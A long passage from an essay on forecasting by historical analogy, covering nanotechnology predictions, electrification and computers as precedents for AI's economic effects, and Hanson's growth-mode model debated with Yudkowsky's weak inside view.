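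Hanson also said that the size of a sudden advantage in the last scenario would depend on the costs just before it, the time a plant takes to copy itself, the length of the lead, and the supply of designs that use the new ability. Yudkowsky emphasized much the same factors. Both left open how likely self-reproduction was.

### The record to 2026

People disagree about whether nanotechnology succeeded partly because the word has two meanings, as Keiper explains in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003). It can refer to the ordinary science of very small structures, such as particles and coatings, or to Drexler's molecular manufacturing.

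Governments often talked about molecular manufacturing, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, while funding other nanoscale research. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes them as betting that nanotechnology would change the world as profoundly as microelectronics had. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 and has since spent more than $40 billion on it. In 2003 Congress considered ordering a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. According to The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, the final law ordered a study only of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join by themselves, something chemists had already achieved. Keiper wrote in 2010, in a column excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Recent commentary*, that none of the federal research money had gone to molecular manufacturing.

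The National Research Council committee that reviewed molecular manufacturing found that Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such machines would achieve. It compared this sort of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which came 54 years before the first satellite, and to the space elevator, a cable from the ground into orbit that nobody has built. If molecular manufacturing also took 54 years, counting from the publication of *Nanosystems* in 1992, it would arrive in 2046, so it is too early to say which precedent fits.

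The forecasts that came with dates can already be judged. In the 2000s, Semiconductor Digest's *Making sense of the molecular machine shop* put nanofactories "probably a decade or so away". In a blurb for the 2006 edition of Drexler's book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil saw a clear path to fully realizing Drexler's idea over "the next couple of decades". Nobody has built a nanofactory, or anything close to one. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a review of the field, finds little success in building the kind of machines Drexler originally described. Contrary Research quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that people were still building tools to build the tools they would need.

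This failure is only weak evidence that molecular manufacturing is impossible, because the work received so little money. It is stronger evidence against the idea that the technology would arrive soon whatever governments did. Drexler regarded its development as inevitable, but molecular manufacturing had few paying customers, while computers and transistors had them at every stage.

Market forecasts are harder to score. Drexler recalls that the new nanotechnology establishment projected a trillion-dollar market within ten years. The consulting firm Lux Research later counted the full price of every product with a nanotechnology component and put sales at $339 billion in 2010 and $731 billion in 2012. By that count, the forecast was too high, but not absurdly so. But counting this way means a phone or a car can add hundreds of dollars or more to the total because of materials worth very little.

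Many nanotechnology products are modest. An inventory begun in 2005 by a Washington research center listed about 1,800 consumer products by 2015. The most common nanomaterial in them was silver, which companies add to products such as socks and food containers to kill bacteria. Some later uses matter much more. Tiny fat particles carried the genetic material in the Pfizer and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines into people's cells, and the most advanced computer chips have parts only a few nanometres across. Because microelectronics now works at this scale, nanotechnology can be said to have had effects as large as those of microelectronics.

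Chipmaking also lets us check a trend. In 2006 the narrowest wires on the newest chips were about 90 nanometres wide, and the National Research Council noted that halving this width every five years would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years. Twenty years later, the trend implies wires roughly 6 nanometres wide (90/2⁴), and the narrowest in mass production are closer to 10. Chip generation names such as "2-nanometre" no longer describe the size of any part. Manufacturers are a little behind the trend, and they got this far by a method unrelated to assemblers.

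### Drexler's successful forecast

Drexler's forecast about proteins did much better. In 1981 chemists couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold, and many assumed that designing new ones would have to wait until they could. Drexler argued that design could come first. Natural proteins evolved to fold reliably, which doesn't make their folds easy to predict, but an engineer can choose sequences that are unusually stable and predictable. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ were predictable, there would still be 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

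By 1988 researchers had designed a small protein from scratch. Unfolding it took about 22 kilocalories of energy per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of its size. Reliable prediction of natural proteins' shapes came only in 2020, with the AI system AlphaFold. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (Courbet, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) reports the design of protein axles and rotors that fit together as planned. They closely resemble the machine parts in Drexler's table, but have no motor to drive them. Also in 2022, South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine based on a designed protein.

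Drexler was right about protein design because he asked why it was hard to predict how proteins fold, and noticed that the reason didn't apply to design. The cell was also a close precedent, because designed proteins are made of the same amino acids as natural ones and fold in water, as those do. He was much less successful with the second stage, dry machines made of stiff material, for which the cell was never a close precedent.

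### Genetically modified food

Policymakers in the early 2000s worried more about public opinion than about nanofactories. Many Europeans had rejected genetically modified food, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Officials and scientists feared that the public would reject nanotechnology too, especially after the campaigning organization ETC Group called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended involving the public before attitudes hardened.

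The backlash against genetically modified food had several causes that nanotechnology mostly lacked. Mad cow disease had just badly damaged trust in European food regulators. The first modified crops helped farmers and seed companies but offered almost no benefit to the shoppers who were being asked to eat them. Most buyers encountered nanotechnology in sunscreens, displays and computer chips, where they could see some benefit and didn't have to eat the product.

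Nanotechnology met no general backlash. Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 public surveys in 2009 and found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by three to one. About 44% were unsure, however, so opinion could still have turned. It could also have turned in 2006, when about 100 Germans had trouble breathing after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. Protesters disrupted public debates in France, and in 2011 a letter bomb injured two professors in Mexico, but neither the protests nor the bombing won wide support.

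The warning may have helped prevent what it predicted, since governments responded by paying for public discussions and safety research. That can't be the main explanation, because most people in the surveys had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. The analogy came closest to being right about food. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide in food, a white coloring that contains some nanoparticles, because its food safety agency could not rule out damage to DNA.

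### Asbestos

The comparison with asbestos concerned the health risks of carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. Asbestos fibers cause cancer partly because they are thin enough to travel deep into the lungs, too long for the body's cleaning cells to swallow, and durable enough to stay there for decades. Some nanotubes are also thin, long and durable, so toxicologists had a specific cause of harm to look for.

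In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles that of the lungs. Within a week, long nanotubes had caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibers, while short or tangled nanotubes had caused very little. These results supported the analogy with asbestos for long nanotubes and counted against it for short or tangled ones. The experiment did not show that people would breathe in enough nanotubes to become ill.

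Health agencies have since drawn a similar distinction. In 2013 the US workplace safety research agency recommended an exposure limit of one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of air. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one long, rigid type as possibly carcinogenic in 2014 and found too little evidence to classify the rest.

Nobody has reported a wave of nanotube cancers, but that is weak evidence that nanotubes are safe. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to asbestos, usually appears 30 years or more after exposure, and companies began making nanotubes in large amounts only in the 2000s. Far fewer people have breathed nanotubes than breathed asbestos, and most nanotubes end up sealed inside plastics and batteries. If workers in the early factories inhaled dangerous amounts, doctors might not see most cases until the 2030s or later.

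## Did electrification predict what computers would do, and do both predict AI?

By the 1980s American companies were spending heavily on computers, but output per hour of work was growing at only about half its earlier postwar rate. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

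In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David answered Solow by comparing computers to the electrification of American factories, which also took decades to raise productivity. Productivity growth picked up a few years later, and the paper is now probably the best-known success of forecasting by analogy.

### From shafts to wires

In an 1880s factory, a steam engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners packed their machines close to the engine, often on several floors. Every shaft turned whenever the engine ran, and a repair to one could stop work in the whole building.

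Electric motors changed little of this at first. Many owners put a motor where the engine had been, or used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for several machines. The large gains came from "unit drive", with a separate motor on each machine. Because power came through a wire, owners could build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and shut down one section without stopping the rest.

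The first central power stations opened in 1881. In 1899, according to David, electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Motors did not supply half of that power until about two decades later. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

Productivity was also slow to rise. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

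Engineers had understood the advantages of electricity by 1900, but a steam-powered factory that still worked was too valuable to scrap, and unit drive usually needed a new building. Owners who added motors to their old shafts had more equipment for much the same output, which lowered their measured productivity. Architects and engineers had to learn the new designs one factory at a time, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Workers also gained more control over their own machines, so owners had to change how they recruited, trained and paid people, as the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains.

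Productivity sped up most in the industries that added the most motors, and David linked about half of the total acceleration to them. Motors may have caused less of it, because industries with fast-growing demand were building new factories anyway and would have gained from other new methods. Changes in the labor market also contributed. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, until war and then new laws stopped them. David and Wright report that factory wages rose 50% to 70% more than prices over the following decade or so, which gave owners a strong reason to use their workers more productively.

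### David's argument

David compared the history of computers with that of electricity. The microprocessor dated from about 1970, so people in 1990 were as far from it as people in 1900 had been from the first power stations. Only about 10% of the world's businesses used computers. David argued that twenty years of disappointing statistics did not show that computers were unimportant, just as they had not shown that electricity was.

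A single past case is enough for that argument because it refutes the general claim that an important technology must raise productivity within 20 years, just as birds refuted the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly. But the case cannot show that computers would eventually raise productivity, because a useless technology also fails to raise it.

David needed a shared cause to expect computers to raise productivity as electrification had, and he had a plausible one in that each technology was useful mainly to firms that reorganized around it. The IMF (2025) describes steam as moving workers into factories, electricity as changing production lines, and computers as reshaping administration. A company that typed its paper forms into a computer but kept every step of the old procedure was like a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

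Researchers later found good evidence for this cause. Productivity growth in Western Europe slowed after 1995, although European companies could buy the same computers as American ones. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared workplaces within Britain and found that American-owned ones got more out of their computers than other workplaces did. When an American company took over a British workplace, the gains from its computers rose. The machines and the country stayed the same, so the difference probably came from management.

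David warned against taking the analogy too literally. Factories wear out and their owners eventually have to replace them, but a company's records and procedures don't wear out, so it can keep them for decades. Designing a good way for people to work with a computer is also harder than wiring up a lamp. Both differences suggested that computers might take even longer than motors.

### The boom and its early end

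The economist Chad Syverson calculated these averages for the United States in 2017.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s. Some of this came from rapid progress in making chips and computers, which didn't require customers to reorganize and so isn't part of David's mechanism.

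David's comparison implies a date for the computer productivity boom, although he did not give one. Factory productivity took off about 40 years after the first power stations, and counting 40 years from the microprocessor gives a date of about 2010. The boom actually began in 1995 and was over by 2010. The comparison fits much better if we count from 1951, when the first commercial computers went on sale, because the boom then began 44 years later. A forecaster in 1990 could have defended either starting point, because the analogy gives no way to choose between them.

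The comparison works better if we measure adoption instead of years. Growth in American factories took off around the time electric motors came to supply half the power. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and about half did by 1997, two years into the boom. Both cases fit the idea that the payoff depends on how widely people have adopted the technology, although two cases can't establish that half is a threshold.

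The analogy did not show how long the boom would last. David and Wright describe the 1920s as, in many respects, the start of a period of high growth that continued into the 1970s. In their 2003 essay, they saw signs that faster growth from information technology was still to come, shortly before growth fell by more than half. The length of a boom matters because growth of 2.8% a year instead of 1.5% makes output per hour about 14% higher after ten years, but about 89% higher after 50.

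The economist Robert Gordon used the same history to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued in 2000 that computers did not measure up to the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity, the car engine and indoor plumbing, and that much of the recent improvement would not last. Growth stayed high for about four more years, so he was too pessimistic at first, but he was closer than the optimists about the decade that followed.

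So electrification gave people in 1990 a good reason not to dismiss computers, and some reason to expect gains once firms had reorganized. They could not have used it to predict the size of those gains, and anyone who used it to predict a second 1920s followed by decades of high growth would have been wrong.

### From computers to AI

Many writers now use electrification to forecast the effects of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made it a central example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor.

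They separate the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Each step has its own speed limit. A laboratory may release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If the spread of products is the slowest step, faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the whole process.

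Kapoor and Narayanan have since put more weight on how fast AI itself is improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organizational change will set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how people could make trials faster.

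An earlier forecast gives their position some support. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who had recently urged people to stop saying "outside view", published a detailed story about AI up to 2026. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, his predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as he later agreed. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone can be right about what AI will be able to do and still not know what people will do with it.

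As with electricity and computers, companies have to reorganize to make good use of AI, so the analogy has a shared cause. But three differences affect how long the reorganization will take.

The first difference is that AI needs no new buildings. It reaches customers over the internet, on devices they already own, so the slowest part of electrification, replacing old buildings, has no direct counterpart. David's point about computers partly offsets this advantage, since old procedures don't wear out as old buildings do.

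Unlike an electric motor, an AI system may also be able to do some of the reorganizing, such as mapping a company's procedures, rewriting its software and training its staff. This would shorten the delay if a lack of knowledge is holding companies back, but it would help much less if the obstacle is a regulator or a manager who would lose a department.

Finally, AI can help to improve AI, and the history of electricity offers no guidance on how much. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated AI development at Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI does much better on tasks with answers that are easy to check than on open-ended ones, and that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their tests. Both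 findings could be right, since much of the work in an AI company is writing and testing code.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) offer a better way to think about that third difference by comparing AI with a light bulb, a dynamo and a microscope. The light bulb made people more productive as it spread, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because it kept improving and led to many other inventions. The microscope made research more productive, so it could keep leading to discoveries long after every laboratory had one. Baily and colleagues see signs of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI, but they expect companies to take a long time to absorb it.

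Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a technology eventually raises output per hour by a fraction G, and the gain takes T years to spread through the economy. While it spreads, it adds this much to growth each year:

(1 + G)^(1/T) − 1

A total gain of 30% adds 2.7 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread over 10 years, but only 0.9 if it is spread over 30. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the length of that period, T, while the microscope comparison is mainly about the size of the total gain, G, because a technology that speeds up research could keep raising the total for as long as people use it.

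### Krugman's missing episodes

In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good precedent because studying it helped economists understand and predict the slow payoff from computers. But he warns against relying on it alone, and thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight.

The computer boom ended disappointingly early. A forecaster who uses either electrification or computers as the model for AI expects a delay and then high growth, which would last a long time if AI follows electrification but only about ten years if it follows computers. The computer is arguably the closer precedent, since AI runs on computers and companies use both mainly to handle information.

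The other episode is the boom after the Second World War. Krugman says it was not caused by radical new technologies. If productivity can grow at 2.7% a year for a quarter of a century without such technologies, a rise in the 2020s would not prove that AI was responsible.

American output per hour grew by roughly 2% a year from 2019 to 2025, faster than in the decade before but well below the rate of the computer boom. Part of that period preceded the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the pandemic disrupted much of the rest. The figures are consistent with either a modest early contribution from AI or none.

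AI adoption has moved faster. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, publishes an index of the share of its American customers that pay for AI. The index passed 50% in 2026, according to Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*. Ramp's customers probably adopt new technology earlier than most businesses, and a broader survey by the US Census Bureau found that under a fifth of firms were using AI at the end of 2025.

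Even if the true share were 50%, it would not mean that AI had reached the stage electricity had in 1919. Motors already supplied half of factory power by then, but group drive was still common and most of the gains were still to come. A company that buys its staff a chatbot counts as a user just as much as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. To compare AI with electricity, we would need to know how many companies have rebuilt their work.

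### Horses

In *What times are these*, Tooze quotes a darker comparison from the historian Niall Ferguson, who asked, "Are we the horses?" The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Cars, trucks and tractors could do nearly everything a working horse did, eventually for less than the cost of feeding one. The economy grew enormously, but that growth did not create other work for horses.

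Steam had affected horses differently. The number of working horses in Britain kept rising until about 1901, long after the railways arrived. Trains took over the long journeys, but horses still carried goods and passengers to and from the stations, so more trains meant more work for horses. A forecaster in 1890 could have looked back at 60 years of railways and concluded that engines would not reduce the demand for horses.

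The main difference between people and horses is that people can learn new jobs and horses mostly couldn't. People also own property and vote, so they could live on income from machines or tax it, even if nobody needed their labor. Being able to learn new jobs protects workers only while there are jobs that people do better or more cheaply than AI. If AI systems learn new jobs as fast as people do, workers would have to rely on their property and votes.

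### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution suggests a better outcome, but only after a long and difficult wait. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, and made its largest contribution, about 0.4 percentage points a year, between 1850 and 1870. The IMF explains that the industries using steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity growth much.

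Workers waited a long time to share in the gains. Another economic historian, Robert Allen, found that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%. Wages then began to catch up, and living standards eventually rose far above any earlier level.

Steam engines replaced muscle, but factories and railways still needed people to plan, keep accounts, repair machines and teach. Much of the later growth in wages came from this kind of work, which AI competes for. Someone who expects wages to recover as they did after 1840 therefore needs to explain what work people will do that machines can't.

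The trend in the delays for steam, electricity and computers depends on which starting dates we choose. Steam took about 80 years from Watt's patent, electricity about 40 from the first power stations, and computers 25 from the microprocessor, so each delay was between 50% and 63% of the one before. If AI follows the same pattern, its delay should be about 12 to 16 years. That delay would end between 2024 and 2028 if we count from the neural network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012, or between 2034 and 2038 if we count from ChatGPT. But if we count computers from 1951, their delay was slightly longer than electricity's, so the delays don't shorten steadily and we can't extend the pattern to AI.

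### The Manhattan Project

People who see AI as a race between countries often compare it to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built an atomic bomb in about three years. The comparison suggests that a government with enough money and talent can develop a decisive technology first and then decide what to do with it.

Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project fails because the two are funded differently. The government funded the bomb and nobody expected to profit from it, whereas private companies are building AI with enormous sums from investors who expect a return. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, but stopping the AI boom might. A government that wanted to slow AI down would therefore face economic pressures that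 nobody faced in 1942.

An atomic bomb has one use, and a single test showed that it worked, whereas AI has millions of users who find out gradually what it can and can't do. The Manhattan Project is a better precedent for the narrow question of whether a large, well-funded effort can quickly solve a hard technical problem once the basic science is known.

### Precedents with known endings

Tooze objects more broadly to all such comparisons. People who feel uncertain look to history for a story that resembles the present, and readers already know how that story ended. Fascism lost, and the nuclear arms race did not end in nuclear war. Choosing such a story implies that things will turn out well this time too, even if the writer never says so. Tooze thinks this leads people to underestimate both the danger and how new their situation is.

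In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens makes a similar complaint and attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

Tooze's argument is stronger as a point about selection. Economists study electrification because it succeeded. Supersonic passenger planes and nuclear-powered merchant ships also disappointed people for decades, but no boom followed. The example of horses is an exception to Tooze's pattern, because we know how it ended and the outcome is not reassuring.

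By contrast, Westenberg argues in *Congratulations on Your Unprecedented Crisis* that feeling you are living through something unprecedented is poor evidence that you are, because the feeling is so common. People who lived through the Black Death thought nothing like it had ever happened, and so did people in earlier and later plagues. The warning is fair, but a crisis with a precedent can still be a disaster. The Black Death had a precedent in the Plague of Justinian and still killed perhaps a third of Europe's population.

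### Telling the precedents apart

Some results would not help anyone choose between these precedents. Weak productivity growth over the next few years would fit electrification, steam and a technology that never raises productivity noticeably. An economic effect about as large as the internet's would not settle much either. In their joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, people who expect AI to change the world within years and people who expect it to take decades both say they expect an effect of that size (Kapoor et al., 2025).

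The precedents differ more in what they imply over a longer period.

| Precedent | What we should see if AI follows it |
|---|---|
| Electrification | Small gains until organizations redesign their work, then faster growth in nearly every industry for decades |
| Computers | About ten years of faster growth, then a return to the old rate while people go on using AI |
| Industrial Revolution | Output per worker rises well before wages do, and people find new kinds of work |
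| Horses | Wages fall in one occupation after another, and AI takes the new kinds of work as well |
| Manhattan Project | Governments take control of the leading projects, and one country gains a decisive lead |

For years, AI's effects would look similar whether they were following the Industrial Revolution or the replacement of horses by engines, since in both cases output rises and many workers don't benefit. The best early sign would come from people who lose their jobs to AI. The Industrial Revolution is the better guide if they move into new kinds of work and keep it, while the horses are the better guide if AI takes over that work within a year or two of its appearing.

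Researchers could test sooner whether AI is following the electrification precedent by comparing new companies with old ones that use the same AI models. If the need to reorganize is delaying the gains from AI, new companies should gain much more than established rivals, because they have no old procedures to replace. If AI can take over workers' tasks without any redesign, both should gain quickly. If neither gains much, the problem is more likely to be the technology.

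But new companies also differ from old ones in other ways, and failed ones soon disappear from the data. A better method would be to follow the same workplace before and after new managers reorganize it, as Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen did with British workplaces that American companies took over.

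## Do past leaps in economic growth tell us whether another is coming?

Electricity and computers changed American growth by a percentage point or two a year, but growth has changed far more over thousands of years. When most people farmed, the world economy took about 900 years to double. More recently, it doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. Hanson has argued since the late 1990s that such leaps follow a pattern, and that after the next one the economy could double every few weeks.

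### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) starts from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output in prehistory, but most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so De Long could estimate it largely from population size. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones from genetic research, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

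Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, and no single doubling time comes close to fitting all those points. Hanson therefore treated the economy as several parts, each growing exponentially at its own rate. A fast-growing part starts out too small to notice, overtakes the rest, and then determines how fast the whole economy grows. Farming communities, for example, grew for several thousand years before they produced most of the world's output.

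His simpler model adds the parts together. In the one he prefers, a new part can also replace the old one or work alongside it, which makes the transition sharper or more gradual.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

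Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret. It seemed to appear only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple sum to describe in one step. The 6.3 years in the last column is the doubling time that industry would eventually reach, since in that model industry overtakes the old economy only in 2020. Growth should therefore have been speeding up, but the latest doubling took 19 years, which shows no sign of a speedup.

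To estimate the next mode, Hanson counted how many times the doubling time had halved at each transition. In his preferred model it halved 7.9 times with farming and 7.2 times with industry. He added an earlier transition, from the growth of animal brains, which had doubled in maximum size about every 34 million years, to the growth of the foraging population. That was 7.3 halvings. If the next transition brings k halvings, then:

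next doubling time = 6.3 years ÷ 2ᵏ

With k = 7.3, the answer is 2.1 weeks. The other two transitions give 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

To estimate when the next transition would come, Hanson counted how many times the economy had doubled under each mode. Output doubled about nine times under foraging and between seven and eight times under farming, and it had already doubled more than nine times under industry. By that standard, the next transition was due in 1976 or 1996. Brain size doubled about 16 times, which would put the transition in 2072, and another way of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson concluded that a transition was likely within a century, although in the abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000), he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one might come.

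He restated the argument with rounder figures in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He estimated that growth had sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, so an economy that doubled every 15 years might soon double every week to every month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His forecast of a week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier paper instead.

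Hanson also proposed a cause, machines that could do most human mental work. They would affect every sector, and factories could make them much faster than people can raise and educate children. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so an invention that improves one sector can't change overall growth much. Even radical nanotechnology, he wrote, would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which came to less than 10% of the American economy.

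Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum came impressively close by extending a growth mode that had already begun. No new mode began in the twentieth century, so the test provides little evidence about whether anyone could predict one.

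### Adding or removing a transition

Forecasts of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks look remarkably precise, but they depend on which transitions Hanson counts. Suppose that n transitions took the doubling time from D₀ down to D₁. The average speed-up at each one (the geometric mean) is:

(D₀/D₁)^(1/n)

The forecast is today's doubling time divided by this number. The table uses the figures from Hanson's simple sum, with a current doubling time of 15 years.

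| Transitions counted | Average speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 124-fold | 6 weeks |
| Farming only | 267-fold | 3 weeks |
| Industry only | 57-fold | 3 months |
| Foraging, farming and industry | 131-fold | 6 weeks |
| Farming, and industry in two steps | 25-fold | 7 months |

Adding the transition from brain growth to foraging barely changes the average speed-up, because its speed-up was close to the average of the others. Splitting the industrial revolution in two lowers the average a great deal, because the total speed-up since foraging, about 15,300-fold, is then divided among three steps instead of two. Both ways of counting come from Hanson's models.

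The data matter as much as how the transitions are counted. An earlier draft from 2000, quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, used older estimates of prehistoric population, and the same method found an extra transition in the middle of the foraging era, when growth sped up only about 11-fold. If the next transition resembled that one, the economy would double every seven months. The farming and industrial figures were almost the same in both drafts, so the difference came from a few guesses about population hundreds of thousands of years ago. Hanson's first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), had given a range from one month to four years.

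Statisticians have a standard formula for predicting the next value from a small sample. If we treat the speed-ups from farming and industry in the table as two independent draws from the same bell curve, on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the next doubling time will be between 14 minutes and 550 years. Hanson's three preferred figures are much closer together, so they give a range of five days to about a month. But one of the three is the growth of animal brains, which he admits is not directly comparable with economic output. Without it, the range is about a day to six months. All these ranges assume that the next transition will be the same kind of event as the earlier ones.

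### The Weak Inside View

In June 2008 Hanson called his forecast an outside view and warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception (*Outside View of Singularity*). Yudkowsky replied that November in *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems like the curriculum committee's, where the cases have similar causes and people tend to be too optimistic. For a moon rocket, he thought engineers could calculate its path in advance because they understood every part. When something is new and the underlying causes have changed, neither method works. The best anyone can do then is think through the causes and draw loose conclusions, without numbers, where the evidence is very one-sided. He called this the weak inside view.

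He asked why Hanson's transitions had happened, why they had been similar, and whether the same causes were still at work. Someone who can't answer these questions can still extend the pattern, but shouldn't be surprised if it fails.

Yudkowsky's own example was Moore's law, which human engineers produced while their brains ran at the same speed throughout. He was confident that progress would speed up if minds that thought a million times faster took over the work, but he would not say by how much. He thought it was a mistake to extrapolate the old curve through such a change.

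Hanson's list has the same weakness. Farming sped up growth because people could get more food from the same land. Industry did so through machines, fossil fuels and eventually organized research. Both let people produce more, but so did thousands of inventions that did not change the growth rate. One reader suggested adding multicellular life, sex, the first tools and writing to the list. Another replied that Hanson had used the best productivity figures, and that such events were hard to see in them. Two years later, in the discussion of *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky suggested describing the past events without labels such as "singularity". He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI then sounded weak.

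Hanson's reply, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), was more modest than his forecast of a few weeks suggests. He gave a probability of one-quarter to one-half that the series would not continue roughly as before. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's alternative, because it relied on concepts Yudkowsky had largely worked out himself rather than the long-tested concepts of growth economics. Hanson later made this a general rule in *Vet Abstractions*, where he advised people to test their concepts on known examples before trusting them and said that the failure to do so was his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

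In the 2005 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, because simple statistical models often beat experts' intuition. That is a fair reason to take weak data seriously. But the evidence for simple models comes mostly from tasks with many similar cases, such as predicting which students will do well. Nobody has tested these models on sets of two or three events thousands of years apart. Hanson also relied on an untested theory that the size of one transition predicts the size of the next.

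Yudkowsky's method has a weakness too. As a reader pointed out, a forecast with no date can never turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky had the better argument about Hanson's numbers, but his own expectations are still hard to check. Both men agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an enormous effect.

### One accelerating curve

Dividing history into more transitions makes each one smaller. With enough of them, the leaps disappear, leaving an economy that grows faster as it gets bigger. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of this kind to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Without its random part, the core of the model is:

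growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is gross world product, and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means the growth rate rises by about 46% each time the economy doubles, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

If this pattern continued, the 19-year doubling of output that ended in 2019 would be followed by doublings that took 13 years, then 9, then 6, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would take a total of 41 years, so output would become infinite in about 2060. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used the same kind of curve to predict, apparently as a joke, that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date.

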